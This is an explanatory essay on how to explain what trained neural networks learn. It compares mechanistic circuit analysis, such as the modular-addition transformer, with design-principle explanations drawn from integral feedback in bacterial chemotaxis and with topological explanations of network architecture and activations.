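# Whether general design principles can explain what neural networks learn without tracing their circuits

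## What there is to explain in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, the weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's activations. A training program sets the weights. It feeds in examples, expresses the error of the network's outputs as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

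People choose the ingredients that produce a network's trained weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four: the architecture, meaning the operations that turn an input into an output; the data; the task, which the loss expresses; and the learning rule, including the weights' random starting values. Researchers can know all four and record every weight and activation during training. But according to the paper, the ingredients interact nonlinearly and in a very large number of dimensions, so someone who knows all four still cannot generally predict how the trained weights will be organised.

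Nobody has a blueprint for a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers know every number in the network exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still have to study it by observation and conjecture. Researchers disagree about what to look for. Some explain a network by general principles, such as that it is modular, that it has redundant parts, or that its task could be solved in only one way. Others accept no explanation until someone has traced the parts and their interactions.

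### A network that adds round a circle

One case is small enough to follow from end to end. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

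Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network computes with sines and cosines. The first layer turns each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, which places a on a circle for each k. On their account, the middle layers combine the points for a and b into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The last layer then gives each candidate answer c a score built from terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The network relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines peak at the right answer, where the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns, and they largely cancel elsewhere.

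A feature is something that a network represents internally, such as an edge in an image or, in this case, a number's position on a circle. Researchers also use the word for the neuron or pattern of activity that does the representing, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call this the vehicle, and they call what it represents the content. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation, such as the path from the two input numbers through the five frequencies to the scores.

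Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they removed all the other frequencies, it fell by 70%. The last layer draws on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Deleting these directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

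The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activity. For a bypass connection judged unimportant, substituting zero nearly quadrupled the loss, which was tiny to begin with, and substituting the connection's average activity tripled it. Accuracy stayed the same both times. In large networks, researchers often estimate such effects with attribution patching, an approximation that takes less computation. An ablation can also understate what a component contributes if other components compensate for its removal, an effect known as self-repair.

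Even this circuit is disputed. Other researchers had sorted networks of this kind into "clocks", which compose the two rotations as Nanda and colleagues describe, and "pizzas", which add the two points as vectors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a published trained network of each type and found nearly the same flat disc of activity in both, the shape that vector addition produces. They argue that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the circles and frequencies remain part of the explanation, but the account of the middle step needs correcting.

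### Properties and design principles

A property is any fact about a trained network that someone wants explained. Grokking is a property of the addition network, and so is its use of waves. Robustness, the property that comes up most often in this debate, means that a behaviour persists when something disturbs the inputs, parameters or components. An image classifier is robust to noise if it still labels a grainy photograph of a dog as a dog.

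A design principle is a general pattern of organisation that, according to its proponents, explains a property of many different systems. One familiar example is feedback, as in a thermostat that measures the room's temperature and corrects the heating, keeping the room near the set temperature in most weather. Biologists have emphasised a stricter form, integral feedback, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error.

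Two further design principles concern spare capacity. Redundancy means that several components can do the same job, so losing one matters little. Degeneracy means that structurally different components or circuits can produce the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with twin engines and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars. Both engines stop if the fuel runs out, but the oars still work if the wind drops. In *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, two simulated networks of nerve cells generate the same rhythm with quite different ion channels and synapses. According to *Degeneracy*, redundancy and degeneracy both contribute to robustness in living things, but duplicate parts protect only against disturbances of a very specific type. Both terms describe how the parts are arranged, while robustness describes how well the behaviour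 holds up and may have other causes.

Modularity can also be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if its weights form groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. It is functionally modular if different tasks rely on different components, so that an ablation might ruin a model's French but leave its arithmetic intact. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that functional modularity increased with structural modularity in small artificial networks, but only a very high degree of structural modularity ensured it. Networks with moderate structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity. Finding clusters in the weights is therefore not enough to show that the clusters do different jobs.

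### Three questions under one word

A person who asks for an explanation of a trained network may be asking any of these:

- How does this network produce this output?
- Why does this network have this property rather than another?
- Why do networks of this kind share the property?

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses bird flight to draw a related distinction between the aerodynamics that explains why wings can give lift and the feathers, muscles and bones that explain how a bird stays up.

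The circuit explains how the addition network gets 37 from 100 and 50. This is a mechanistic explanation, which shows how parts, their activities and their organisation produce a phenomenon. For such a narrow question, it may be all that anyone could want. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes that position on a single well-defined behaviour of one network at one time, but treats questions about how a network will generalise, or what it will do after further training, as more demanding.

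Even a complete description of the finished circuit would not explain why the network uses waves rather than a memorised table. To answer that, Nanda and colleagues had to follow the training run. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The wave circuit formed over the next 8,000, but performance on unseen pairs was still poor. Then the memorised solution faded and performance on unseen pairs jumped. They attribute the change to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, because the wave circuit does the job with smaller weights than the memorised solution. In their comparison runs, networks without weight decay or some similar restraint did not grok.

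It would also not explain why networks in general arrive at waves on this task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks of different architectures on a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition as a special case. The networks all used the same general algorithm, but they differed in which of its possible components they used (the counterparts of the five frequencies), how many they used, and the order in which these appeared. The differences depended partly on the random starting point. The paper concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand behaviour across networks. "Why waves?" and "why frequency 14?" also seem to need different kinds of answer, since the best answer to the second may be chance in the starting values.

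In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) address the general question directly, noting that circuit analyses typically leave it open. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across the whole dataset, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong one. They asked which network has the largest margin for a fixed total size of weights. For modular addition, they proved that in every such network, each neuron's weights form waves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other arrangements of weights also fit all the data, but with a smaller margin. In experiments with weak regularisation, a mild penalty on large weights, training approached the solution they had derived.

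The proof covers a stylised network with one hidden layer, units that square their input, and at least 4(p − 1) of those units for addition modulo p. It requires all the frequencies to appear, and for p = 113 there are 56, whereas the transformer used five. The proof therefore gives a good reason to expect waves but does not account for the particular network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a later paper, still described a precise theoretical explanation of how such features emerge as an open problem. Finding which neurons in a given network carry frequency 14 also still requires examining that network, because the theorem does not specify them.

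### Dependence and correlation

The same test applies to all these answers. An explanation has to identify a fact that the outcome depends on, so that if the fact had been different, the outcome would have been too. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence. This dependence also makes explanations useful. Williams and colleagues, citing the philosopher James Woodward, consider it a chief virtue of mechanistic explanations that they show how someone might change or control the phenomenon.

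A correlation does not pass the test. Ice cream sales rise and fall with shark attacks, an example Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, but closing the ice cream stalls would not prevent attacks. Correlations inside networks can mislead in the same way. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies as a main limitation of the method. The activations may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which no later step uses.

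A probe can be wrong even about whether a concept is present in a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on activations that did not contain the concept it was supposed to detect. The probe did no better than chance when the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task. Its accuracy rose as the correlation in the data increased, because it was picking up the main-task information instead.

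Ablation addresses the difficulty by changing the supposed cause. Nanda and colleagues called the periodic patterns in their network merely suggestive, so they went on to remove frequencies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, make this kind of test part of the definition of a representation. The activations must carry the information, removing it must harm performance, and inserting it where it does not belong must produce the corresponding mistake.

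The test does not by itself favour circuits, because a claim about training can also pass it. The runs without weight decay test such a claim by making the change before training instead of inside the finished network. A survey that found only that modular networks also tend to be robust would fail, since a third factor, such as size, could produce both.

There are four views about which dependences are explanatory. On the design-principle view, which comes from systems biology, a general pattern of organisation can explain a property without anyone tracing the mechanism. On the topological view, the explanation is a structural fact on which the behaviour depends, such as a pattern of connectivity or the shape of a space. On a third view, the explanation lies in the task, the data and the training process; Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of learning will play the role for the insides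 of networks that evolution plays in biology. Mechanists reply that a principle explains only through a mechanism, so someone must still find the parts and show what they do. Proponents of the four views disagree about how modular trained networks are, where that modularity comes from, whether redundancy explains why networks survive damage, and whether a behaviour has one circuit or several.

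## The view that a design principle explains without the mechanism

The case for explaining by design principles comes from the philosophy of biology, chiefly from Wouters and Pierre-Alain Braillard. Wouters coined the term "design explanation" in 2007 for answers to questions such as why fish breathe with gills rather than lungs, and Braillard applied it to systems biology in 2010. A design explanation shows why a system with a given function must be organised in a certain way, or would be expected to be.

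In *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, Green and Jones (2016) describe how Wouters's explanations work. Each starts with a requirement, such as taking in enough oxygen, and adds constraints that hold for any animal. For instance, gases diffuse at limited rates, and an animal that doubles in length has eight times the volume but only four times the skin area. These constraints rule out most conceivable breathing organs, including ones that no animal has ever had. The explanation leaves out how gills evolved and how they work.

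Wouters asks why one design is better than another, whereas Braillard asks which organisation a function requires. Wei Fang (2022), in *Design Principles and Mechanistic Explanation*, distinguishes these questions and gives Braillard's reasons for thinking that design principles do not explain mechanistically. One reason is that design principles are more general. In Braillard's example, there are many ways to build an amplifier, but all of them must follow the same principles of amplification. This reason is weak on its own, because descriptions of mechanisms can also be more or less abstract. Braillard's stronger reason is that a mechanistic explanation shows how parts cause a behaviour, while a design explanation starts with the behaviour and identifies the organisation it depends on, and this dependence is not causal.

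Brigandt, Green and O'Malley stress in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* that the question for Braillard is which designs could physically do the job, regardless of how natural selection then acted on them. He does not mean that a need creates the structure that meets it.

### Exact adaptation in a bacterium

The standard example is how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises, it tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer. Once the concentration stops changing, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value, even though the concentration is now higher. Biologists call this exact or perfect adaptation. It keeps the bacterium sensitive to further changes across a wide range of concentrations.

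The molecules involved are well known. Receptors in the cell membrane switch between an active and an inactive state, and active receptors send a signal that causes tumbling. Attractant makes the receptors less likely to be active. The cell compensates with an enzyme, CheR, that attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, making them more likely to be active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags.

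Early models got exact adaptation by assuming that the reaction rates had precisely the right values. Barkai and Leibler proposed a model without this requirement in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997). They took a version that adapted perfectly and randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two. More than 80% of the altered versions stayed within about 15% of perfect adaptation. Most of the rate constants could individually vary by several orders of magnitude with little effect.

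Other properties of the model were fragile. Its adaptation time and the level of activity it returned to both varied a great deal. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, found the same pattern in experiments. When protein concentrations varied, adaptation stayed precise, but the steady behaviour and the adaptation time changed substantially.

### Why the error disappears

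Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced this robustness to integral feedback, a principle that engineers already used. The argument takes only a few lines. Let y be the activity of the receptors, L the amount of attractant, and m a memory, which in the bacterium is the number of methyl groups. Activity depends on the other two in some way, y = f(L, m). Let y0 be the level to which activity returns, and suppose that the memory changes according to

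dm/dt = k(y0 − y)

where k is a positive constant. The memory grows while activity is too low and shrinks while it is too high. At a steady state nothing changes, so dm/dt is zero. Since k is not zero, y must equal y0. Neither L nor the form of f appears in this result, and the size of k makes no difference to it.

The name comes from solving the equation for m. The memory at any time is its starting value plus k times the integral of y0 − y, a running total of past errors. In the simplest case, activity is y = y0 + m − L. If L jumps from 0 to 2, activity drops by 2, and m rises until it reaches 2 and activity is back at y0. If L jumps to 5, m rises to 5.

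Feedback that responds only to the present error works less well. If m = g(y0 − y), where g is the strength of the correction, the remaining error is L/(1 + g). With g = 9, an attractant level of 2 leaves an error of 0.2, and a level of 5 leaves 0.5. A stronger correction makes the error smaller but never removes it. Feedback can also respond to how fast the error is changing, but of the three kinds only integral feedback gives robust perfect adaptation. John Doyle, who co-wrote the work by Yi and colleagues, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof is "an old theorem in control theory".

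The derivation holds only under three conditions. The steady state must be stable, so more memory must raise activity; if it lowered activity, errors would grow. The target must also be reachable with the limited number of places a receptor has for methyl groups. Finally, the memory m must not decay by itself. If it does, at a rate δm, the simple case above settles with an error of δL/(k + δ), which again depends on the amount of attractant.

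Barkai and Leibler's equation for a simplified version of their network meets these conditions over a range of values. In the notation used here it is

dm/dt = V_R − V_B · y/(K + y)

CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate V_R. CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate that depends on receptor activity y and has a maximum of V_B. If V_R is smaller than V_B, the two rates balance at a single activity, y0 = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R), where K is a constant. The net methylation rate depends only on y and is zero at only one value of y, which is enough for the argument even though the rate is not exactly k(y0 − y). *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* relies on the same feature in a model of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, in which the feedback does not depend explicitly on methylation.

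The equation also explains which properties are fragile. The amounts of the two enzymes enter into y0, so changing them changes the level to which activity returns. In the general form, k affects how quickly activity returns to that level. The exactness of adaptation depends on neither the enzyme amounts nor k. Someone who knew this could explain why adaptation stays exact despite large changes in protein levels, even without knowing what CheB is. The same explanation would apply to other systems that adapt perfectly, such as calcium regulation in mammals, if they contain the same feedback.

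It takes chemistry, however, to find out that *E. coli* contains it. Green and Jones list the four assumptions of Barkai and Leibler's model from which Yi and colleagues derived integral feedback:

- CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors.
- The rate constants of both enzymes hardly depend on how many methyl groups a receptor carries or on whether attractant is bound to it.
- Receptors without methyl groups have negligible activity.
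- The amount of CheR bound to receptors does not depend on the amount of attractant.

A biologist could skip this step only if exact adaptation were impossible without integral feedback. The behaviour alone would then reveal the organisation.

### When integral feedback is also necessary

Yi and colleagues argued that robust perfect adaptation requires integral feedback. According to Green and Jones, they proved this for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. For other systems they appealed to the internal model principle of control theory. Roughly, a system that reliably cancels a type of disturbance must contain something that can generate the same type of signal. For a constant disturbance, that component is an integrator, which can hold a steady output while its input is zero. The principle has several versions, each with its own technical conditions.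 Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, call it well known that systems in a large nonlinear class show robust perfect adaptation if and only if they have integral feedback.

Both "robust" and "perfect" matter here. Suppose the attractant also raises m directly by cL, with no feedback. Activity is then y0 + cL − L, and adaptation is perfect if c is exactly 1. If c drifts to 0.9, activity is off by a tenth of L. Perfect adaptation is therefore possible without integral feedback, but in this case it requires fine-tuning c.

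*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough. In the example above, feedback on the present error with g = 99 removes 99% of the disturbance. If a cell can tolerate the remaining 1%, the theorem gives no reason to expect an integrator.

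Researchers also disagree about what counts as integral feedback. In 2009 Wenzhe Ma and others used a computer to search all possible enzyme networks with three components and found two basic designs that adapt robustly. One is a feedback loop of the kind described above. The other is an incoherent feedforward loop, in which the stimulus affects the output by two routes that push in opposite directions. In the later essay *Design Principles as Minimal Models*, Fang takes this as evidence against Braillard, on the grounds that the function narrows down the possible structures but does not determine one. But Green and Jones mention a review that treats both designs as instances of integral control.

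The claim that integral feedback is necessary may hold for both designs if the term refers to a property of a system's equations, but it is false if the term refers to a wiring diagram with a loop in it. Yi and colleagues wrote that integral control is necessary "in some form", which fits the first meaning. Read that way, the claim is less likely to be wrong but gives a biologist less idea of what to look for in the cell. Braillard himself acknowledged that many design explanations make a structure probable rather than necessary.

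### Design principles as minimal models

Fang argued in a 2022 paper that design principles explain by describing a mechanism, but in a later essay agrees with Braillard that they do not. Fang also denies that they need their own category of explanation, and instead classes them as minimal models, which are deliberately unrealistic models that behave like many different real systems.

The idea comes from the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who illustrate it with a model of fluids. In the model, point particles move on a grid in only six directions, and certain collisions turn them by 60 degrees. No real fluid is like this, but the model accurately reproduces how a fluid's momentum varies across a pipe. Water, petrol and the model have three things in common: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction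 is special. Physicists use a mathematical technique called the renormalisation group to show that the differences between them do not affect the large-scale flow.

According to Batterman and Rice, the explanation comes from showing why the details a crude model gets wrong make no difference to the flow. Without that demonstration, the model's match with the flow would itself be puzzling.

Fang argues that integral feedback explains adaptation in the same way, but concedes that it is unclear whether biology has a technique as rigorous as the renormalisation group. Fang's evidence is more indirect. In one study, a synthetic gene network with two promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on) still adapted after researchers added a third. Fang also cites Serban and Green, who observe that Barkai and Leibler's equations reduce to the formula for integral feedback, and that equations based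 on different chemical assumptions might too.

The account is weaker on what the systems have in common. Fang says they share homeostasis and adaptation, meaning that the output stays at a desired level despite lasting changes in the input. That is very nearly the behaviour to be explained, whereas in the fluid case conservation of momentum is distinct from the pattern of flow in a pipe. The feature used in the derivation, a memory that changes at a rate set by the error alone, is a better candidate for the bacterium.

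The choice affects which systems we group together. Fang compares the bacterium with a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks the circuit. The thermostat responds to the present temperature without keeping a running total of errors, and it holds the room within a range instead of returning it to an exact value. The two systems look alike in what they achieve, but they work on different principles when judged by the equation.

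### What a principle needs in order to explain alone

Green and Jones offer a template for explanations of this kind. It starts with a class of systems that differ in their mechanisms but share some organisation and some behaviour. The next step is to show that general constraints limit how the two can be related, and the last is to infer that the relation holds across the class whatever the details. Together with the requirement of counterfactual dependence, the template suggests four conditions that a design principle must meet to explain without a mechanism:

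1. A defined function. There must be an exact statement of what the system does and under which disturbances. "Returns to y0 after any lasting change in L" qualifies. "Is robust" does not, because, as Barkai and Leibler point out, some properties of a network can be robust while others are sensitive.
2. A derivation. The property must follow from the organisation, or the organisation from the property, under stated assumptions.
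3. Irrelevance of detail. There must be a reason why systems with different parts behave alike, beyond the observation that they do.
4. A counterfactual. It must be possible to say what would happen if the organisation were different, as with the leaking memory.

Integral feedback meets all four. So does a theorem in Shinar and Feinberg's *Structural Sources of Robustness in Biochemical Reaction Networks* (2010), at least for an idealised class of chemical networks. It shows that certain structural features guarantee that the concentration of one substance stays the same when the amounts of the others change. It does not show that these features are necessary for such stability.

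A principle that fails to explain a system can still be useful in research. Green and Jones describe how Chen and colleagues compared two models of the switch by which cells destroy themselves. The first model showed the required behaviour with 316 of 3,000 random parameter sets and the second with 31, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the first was more plausible. Comparing the models' robustness helped the researchers decide which mechanism to investigate, but it did not explain how cells die.

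### Applying the conditions to modularity and redundancy

The claim that networks are modular does not yet meet the conditions. *Robustness and modular design of the Drosophila segment polarity network*, by Ma, Lai and colleagues, illustrates how much has to be added. They studied a gene network that maintains sharply bounded stripes in fruit fly embryos. They tested 14,348,907 ways of wiring three components within and between cells, each with 100 random parameter sets. About 1% of the wirings worked with at least one set. For 37,580 wirings, more than a tenth of parameter sets were estimated to work, and all of these wirings contained three kinds of module.

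A module here is a small pattern of wiring. In the simplest successful networks, two of the modules are loops that let a component sustain its own activity, so that a cell can stay either on or off for that component. The third makes two components in neighbouring cells activate each other, which keeps the boundary sharp. Each kind of module corresponds to part of the job. The evidence that all three are needed is an exhaustive search rather than a proof. No tested wiring that lacked any of the three kinds reached the threshold. Having all three did not guarantee robustness, since only 44 of the 108 combinations with one module of each kind were robust.

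The explanation depends on which modules the network has and what each one does, so it would lose most of its content if it said only that the network is modular. Brigandt and colleagues report that even in biology, researchers disagree about whether modularity is a safe assumption, because many see functions that depend on large parts of a network at once.

Anyone who explains a property of trained networks by their modularity must first say which kind of modularity they mean. Suppose damage to the components a network uses for French leaves its arithmetic intact. Functional modularity cannot explain this, because it only restates the fact in general form. Structural modularity might explain it, but a moderate degree may not be enough, so the derivation would have to show how much separation is needed and why. The derivation would also have to hold for different architectures and random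 starting values. To test whether the property depends on separation, researchers would vary it while keeping size, data and accuracy the same.

To run from function to structure, the argument also needs a requirement that modularity helps to meet. Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems evolve faster when they are built from stable sub-assemblies at least has this form. For a trained network, the obvious requirement is a low loss. Training does not ordinarily reward a network for surviving the removal of its parts, unless parts are also removed during training, as in dropout. We therefore cannot assume, as we might for an organism, that a network needs to be robust to damage.

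The benefit of redundancy is easy to derive in a simple case. If three components can each do a job alone, and each fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. This holds whatever the components are made of, as long as their failures are independent and any one of them is enough.

Networks often add up the contributions of their components, which makes the second assumption doubtful. Suppose three components each add 1 point to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has 1.5 points. The right answer stays ahead with 2 points if one component is removed, but falls behind with 1 point if two are removed. The number of components such a network can lose without changing its answer therefore depends on the margin between the answers as well as on how many components do the same job.

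Explaining robustness by redundancy also risks circularity. If the only evidence for redundancy is that removing a component does little harm, then redundancy is just another name for the robustness it is supposed to explain. Researchers need separate evidence that the remaining components can perform the same function. They could then remove the supposed duplicates first and check whether removing the original component now does more harm.

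## The view that a network's topology explains its behaviour

"Topology" has two meanings in this debate. In network science, a system's topology is the pattern of connections between its nodes. In mathematics, topology is the study of features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of pieces and holes. A topological explanation can cite either kind of fact. Like integral feedback, the fact can hold in systems made of quite different parts. But a topological explanation does not have to start from a function the system performs, so it can explain a failure as easily as a success.

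### Kostić's four conditions

The philosopher Daniel Kostić has proposed the most detailed account of these explanations. His standard example uses three kinds of graph that Watts and Strogatz compared in 1998. *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, which he wrote with Khalifa, summarises the comparison. A regular graph has high clustering (a node's neighbours tend to be linked to each other), but a signal needs many steps to cross it. A random graph has short paths but little clustering. A small-world graph has mostly local links and a few long-range ones, which give it both high clustering and short paths. Signals spread through it faster than through the other two.

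Kostić and Halffman, in *Mapping Explanatory Language in Neuroscience*, apply the account to a brain. The fact that a system *a* has the topological property F explains why it has the physical property G if and only if:

- **T1.** *a* is F. The brain is a small-world network.
- **T2.** *a* is G. The brain processes information efficiently.
- **T3.** Had *a* been F′ rather than F, it would have been G′ rather than G. With regular or random wiring, the brain would have been less efficient.
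- **T4.** That *a* is F answers the question of why *a* is G.

T3 requires counterfactual dependence, so a correlation between wiring and efficiency is not enough. T4 ties the explanation to a particular question, since the same fact about wiring may answer one question and be irrelevant to another.

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies a later version of the schema, in which F and G may belong to different things, such as a dataset and the network that classifies it. Rabiza thinks the best way to support T3 is to change F and observe G. Where this is impossible, Rabiza accepts mathematical necessity, simulation, converging evidence or plausible reasoning about how the system works. Accepting plausible reasoning is generous, because people can usually think of a plausible reason for a correlation after finding it.

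### Why Rabiza looks beyond the parts

Rabiza expects that taking networks apart to explain them may stop working as the networks grow. In a large network, what one component does can depend on many others, and the number of combinations to examine grows exponentially. Removing every possible combination of 30 components would take more than a billion runs. Rabiza adds that methods that work on toy models may not work on large ones, and that inspecting single neurons rarely reveals much about overall behaviour. A global property, such as average path length, is still a single number however many components the network has.

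The number of possible interactions is not decisive, though, because most of them may be negligible. The last layer of the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on ten directions of activity, and they found these without testing every combination of neurons. Whether researchers can do the same in large networks is an empirical question, but Rabiza's argument rests mainly on the networks' complexity. Rabiza does not reject mechanistic explanation, and argues for it in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI).

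### One class enclosed by another

Rabiza's clearest example comes from *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), a blog post by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. A network receives a single number x and must distinguish two classes:

A = [−1/3, 1/3]

B = [−1, −2/3] and [2/3, 1]

Class A is in the middle, with part of B on each side. Suppose every hidden layer has only one unit, which applies the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to its weighted input plus a constant. Because this function always rises with z, the unit's output either rises with x everywhere or falls with x everywhere, depending on the sign of the weight. Each later layer preserves or reverses that order, so the output is monotone in x at any depth. The points −5/6 and 5/6 are both in B, and the output at x = 0, which is in A, must lie between their outputs. Any threshold that puts those two points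 on the same side also puts 0 there, so no choice of weights can separate the classes, regardless of the amount of data or number of layers.

Two units in a single layer are enough. Take

s(20(x + 0.5)) − s(20(x − 0.5))

The first term switches from about 0 to about 1 as x passes −0.5, and the second does so as x passes 0.5. Their difference is high only between those points. It is about 0.97 at x = ±1/3 and about 0.03 at x = ±2/3, so a threshold of 0.5 separates A from B.

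In Kostić's schema, the network has one unit per layer (T1) and misclassifies the data (T2). Rabiza's version of T3 is that the network would classify the data accurately if it had two or more units. The mathematics shows that a network with one unit must fail, but only that one with more units could succeed, since training might not find suitable weights.

The same thing happens in two dimensions if A is a disc and B is a ring around it. A layer of two units with a smooth, invertible rule can stretch and bend the plane but not tear it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them. Three units can separate them if their weights point in directions 120 degrees apart. With suitable constants, the sum of their outputs then depends mainly on the distance from the centre, because the effects of moving in any one direction largely cancel.

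From these cases Rabiza infers that n-dimensional datasets cannot be classified without n + 1 units in the hidden layer, but the limit applies when one class encloses the other, not to all datasets. One unit can separate classes on either side of a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, and would be enough here if A contained only negative numbers and B only positive ones. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) contains a theorem that covers the enclosed case. If no layer is wider than the input, a plain network of any depth cannot approximate a function with a bounded level set, that is, a bounded set of inputs on which the function takes a given value. A function that is high on a disc and low around it has such level sets.

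The limit also depends on how the layers are connected. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With a skip connection and a single ReLU unit, a layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. This folds the line at zero, so a threshold of −1/2 then separates A from B with only one unit. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) extends the point far beyond this example, as its title indicates.

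The wiring explains the failure only in combination with a fact about what the units compute. A skip connection solves the problem by changing the wiring, but replacing the logistic function with squaring solves it without any such change. A single unit that computes x² is enough, since x² is below 1/4 throughout A and above 1/4 throughout B.

Olah later doubted how far the approach could go. In a comment on the post *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he wrote that after a decade of trying to understand networks, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He reported more success with circuits and the idea that features correspond to directions in a network's activity.

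### Measuring shape without changing it

No comparable theorem establishes which topological facts matter in large trained networks, so researchers have to rely on measurements. A common method, persistent homology, joins any two points in a set that are closer than some distance ε. As ε grows, points arranged in a ring link up into a loop, which fills in once ε is large enough to reach across. The loop's lifetime is the difference between the values of ε at which it forms and fills in. A long lifetime suggests a real feature of the data, while short-lived loops are often noise. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) presents a tool based on this method for studying classifiers.

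Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, used persistent homology to predict how well image networks perform on unseen images. Their points are the network's own components, usually filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across an image. Two components are close if their activations correlate strongly over the training images, even if no connection joins them. Corneanu and colleagues then calculated the average lifetime of the loops, λ, and the average midpoint between their appearance and disappearance, μ, and fitted the formula

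gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃

where the gap is the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

The gap's correlation averaged −0.76 with λ and 0.82 with μ. Predictions of test performance were off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for recognising objects, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for labelling every pixel of an image. When Corneanu and colleagues left a whole dataset out of the fit, the average error for one network reached about 22 points. They say the method is as accurate as a labelled test set, which is hard to accept because a test on 10,000 images typically misses a true accuracy of 80% by only about 0.4 points. The method also still needs some test data, because setting its three constants requires networks whose gap is already known.

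Corneanu and colleagues did not manipulate λ or μ directly. To obtain a wider range of gaps, they trained networks on 30%, 50% or all of the available data. Less data tends to widen the gap and may also change how the filters correlate, so the amount of data could cause both changes without either depending on the other. A test of T3 would keep the data fixed and raise or lower λ during training, for instance by adding a term to the loss.

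Rabiza also cites work by Purvine and others in which a network's accuracy fell and the topological structure of its activations degraded as the input became noisier. The researchers manipulated the noise, not the topology, and the noise could have caused both changes.

### Changing the wiring

In *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, Stier and Granitzer (2019) generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 nodes to use as network architectures. About half were Watts–Strogatz small-world graphs, and the rest were Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links. They gave each link a direction so that no signal could loop back, placed each graph between 784 inputs and 10 outputs, and trained the resulting network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then tried to predict the networks' accuracy from 25 measures of the graphs, and their best statistical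 model accounted for 97.1% of the variation.

Rabiza focuses on one of these measures, the variance in eccentricity. A node's eccentricity is its greatest distance from any other node, so high variance indicates a mix of long and short routes. Because short routes make training easier and long ones allow more processing, Rabiza proposes high variance as a topological explanation of high accuracy.

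Stier and Granitzer's own figures give this view little support. Four simple counts (nodes, links, nodes with no incoming links and nodes with no outgoing links) accounted for 96.6% of the variation without the other measures. In the full model, where all the importances add up to 1, the number of nodes with no outgoing links had an importance of 0.912, while variance in eccentricity had an importance of 0.002. Variance in eccentricity rose to 0.30 when they left out the four counts, perhaps because it was standing in for them.

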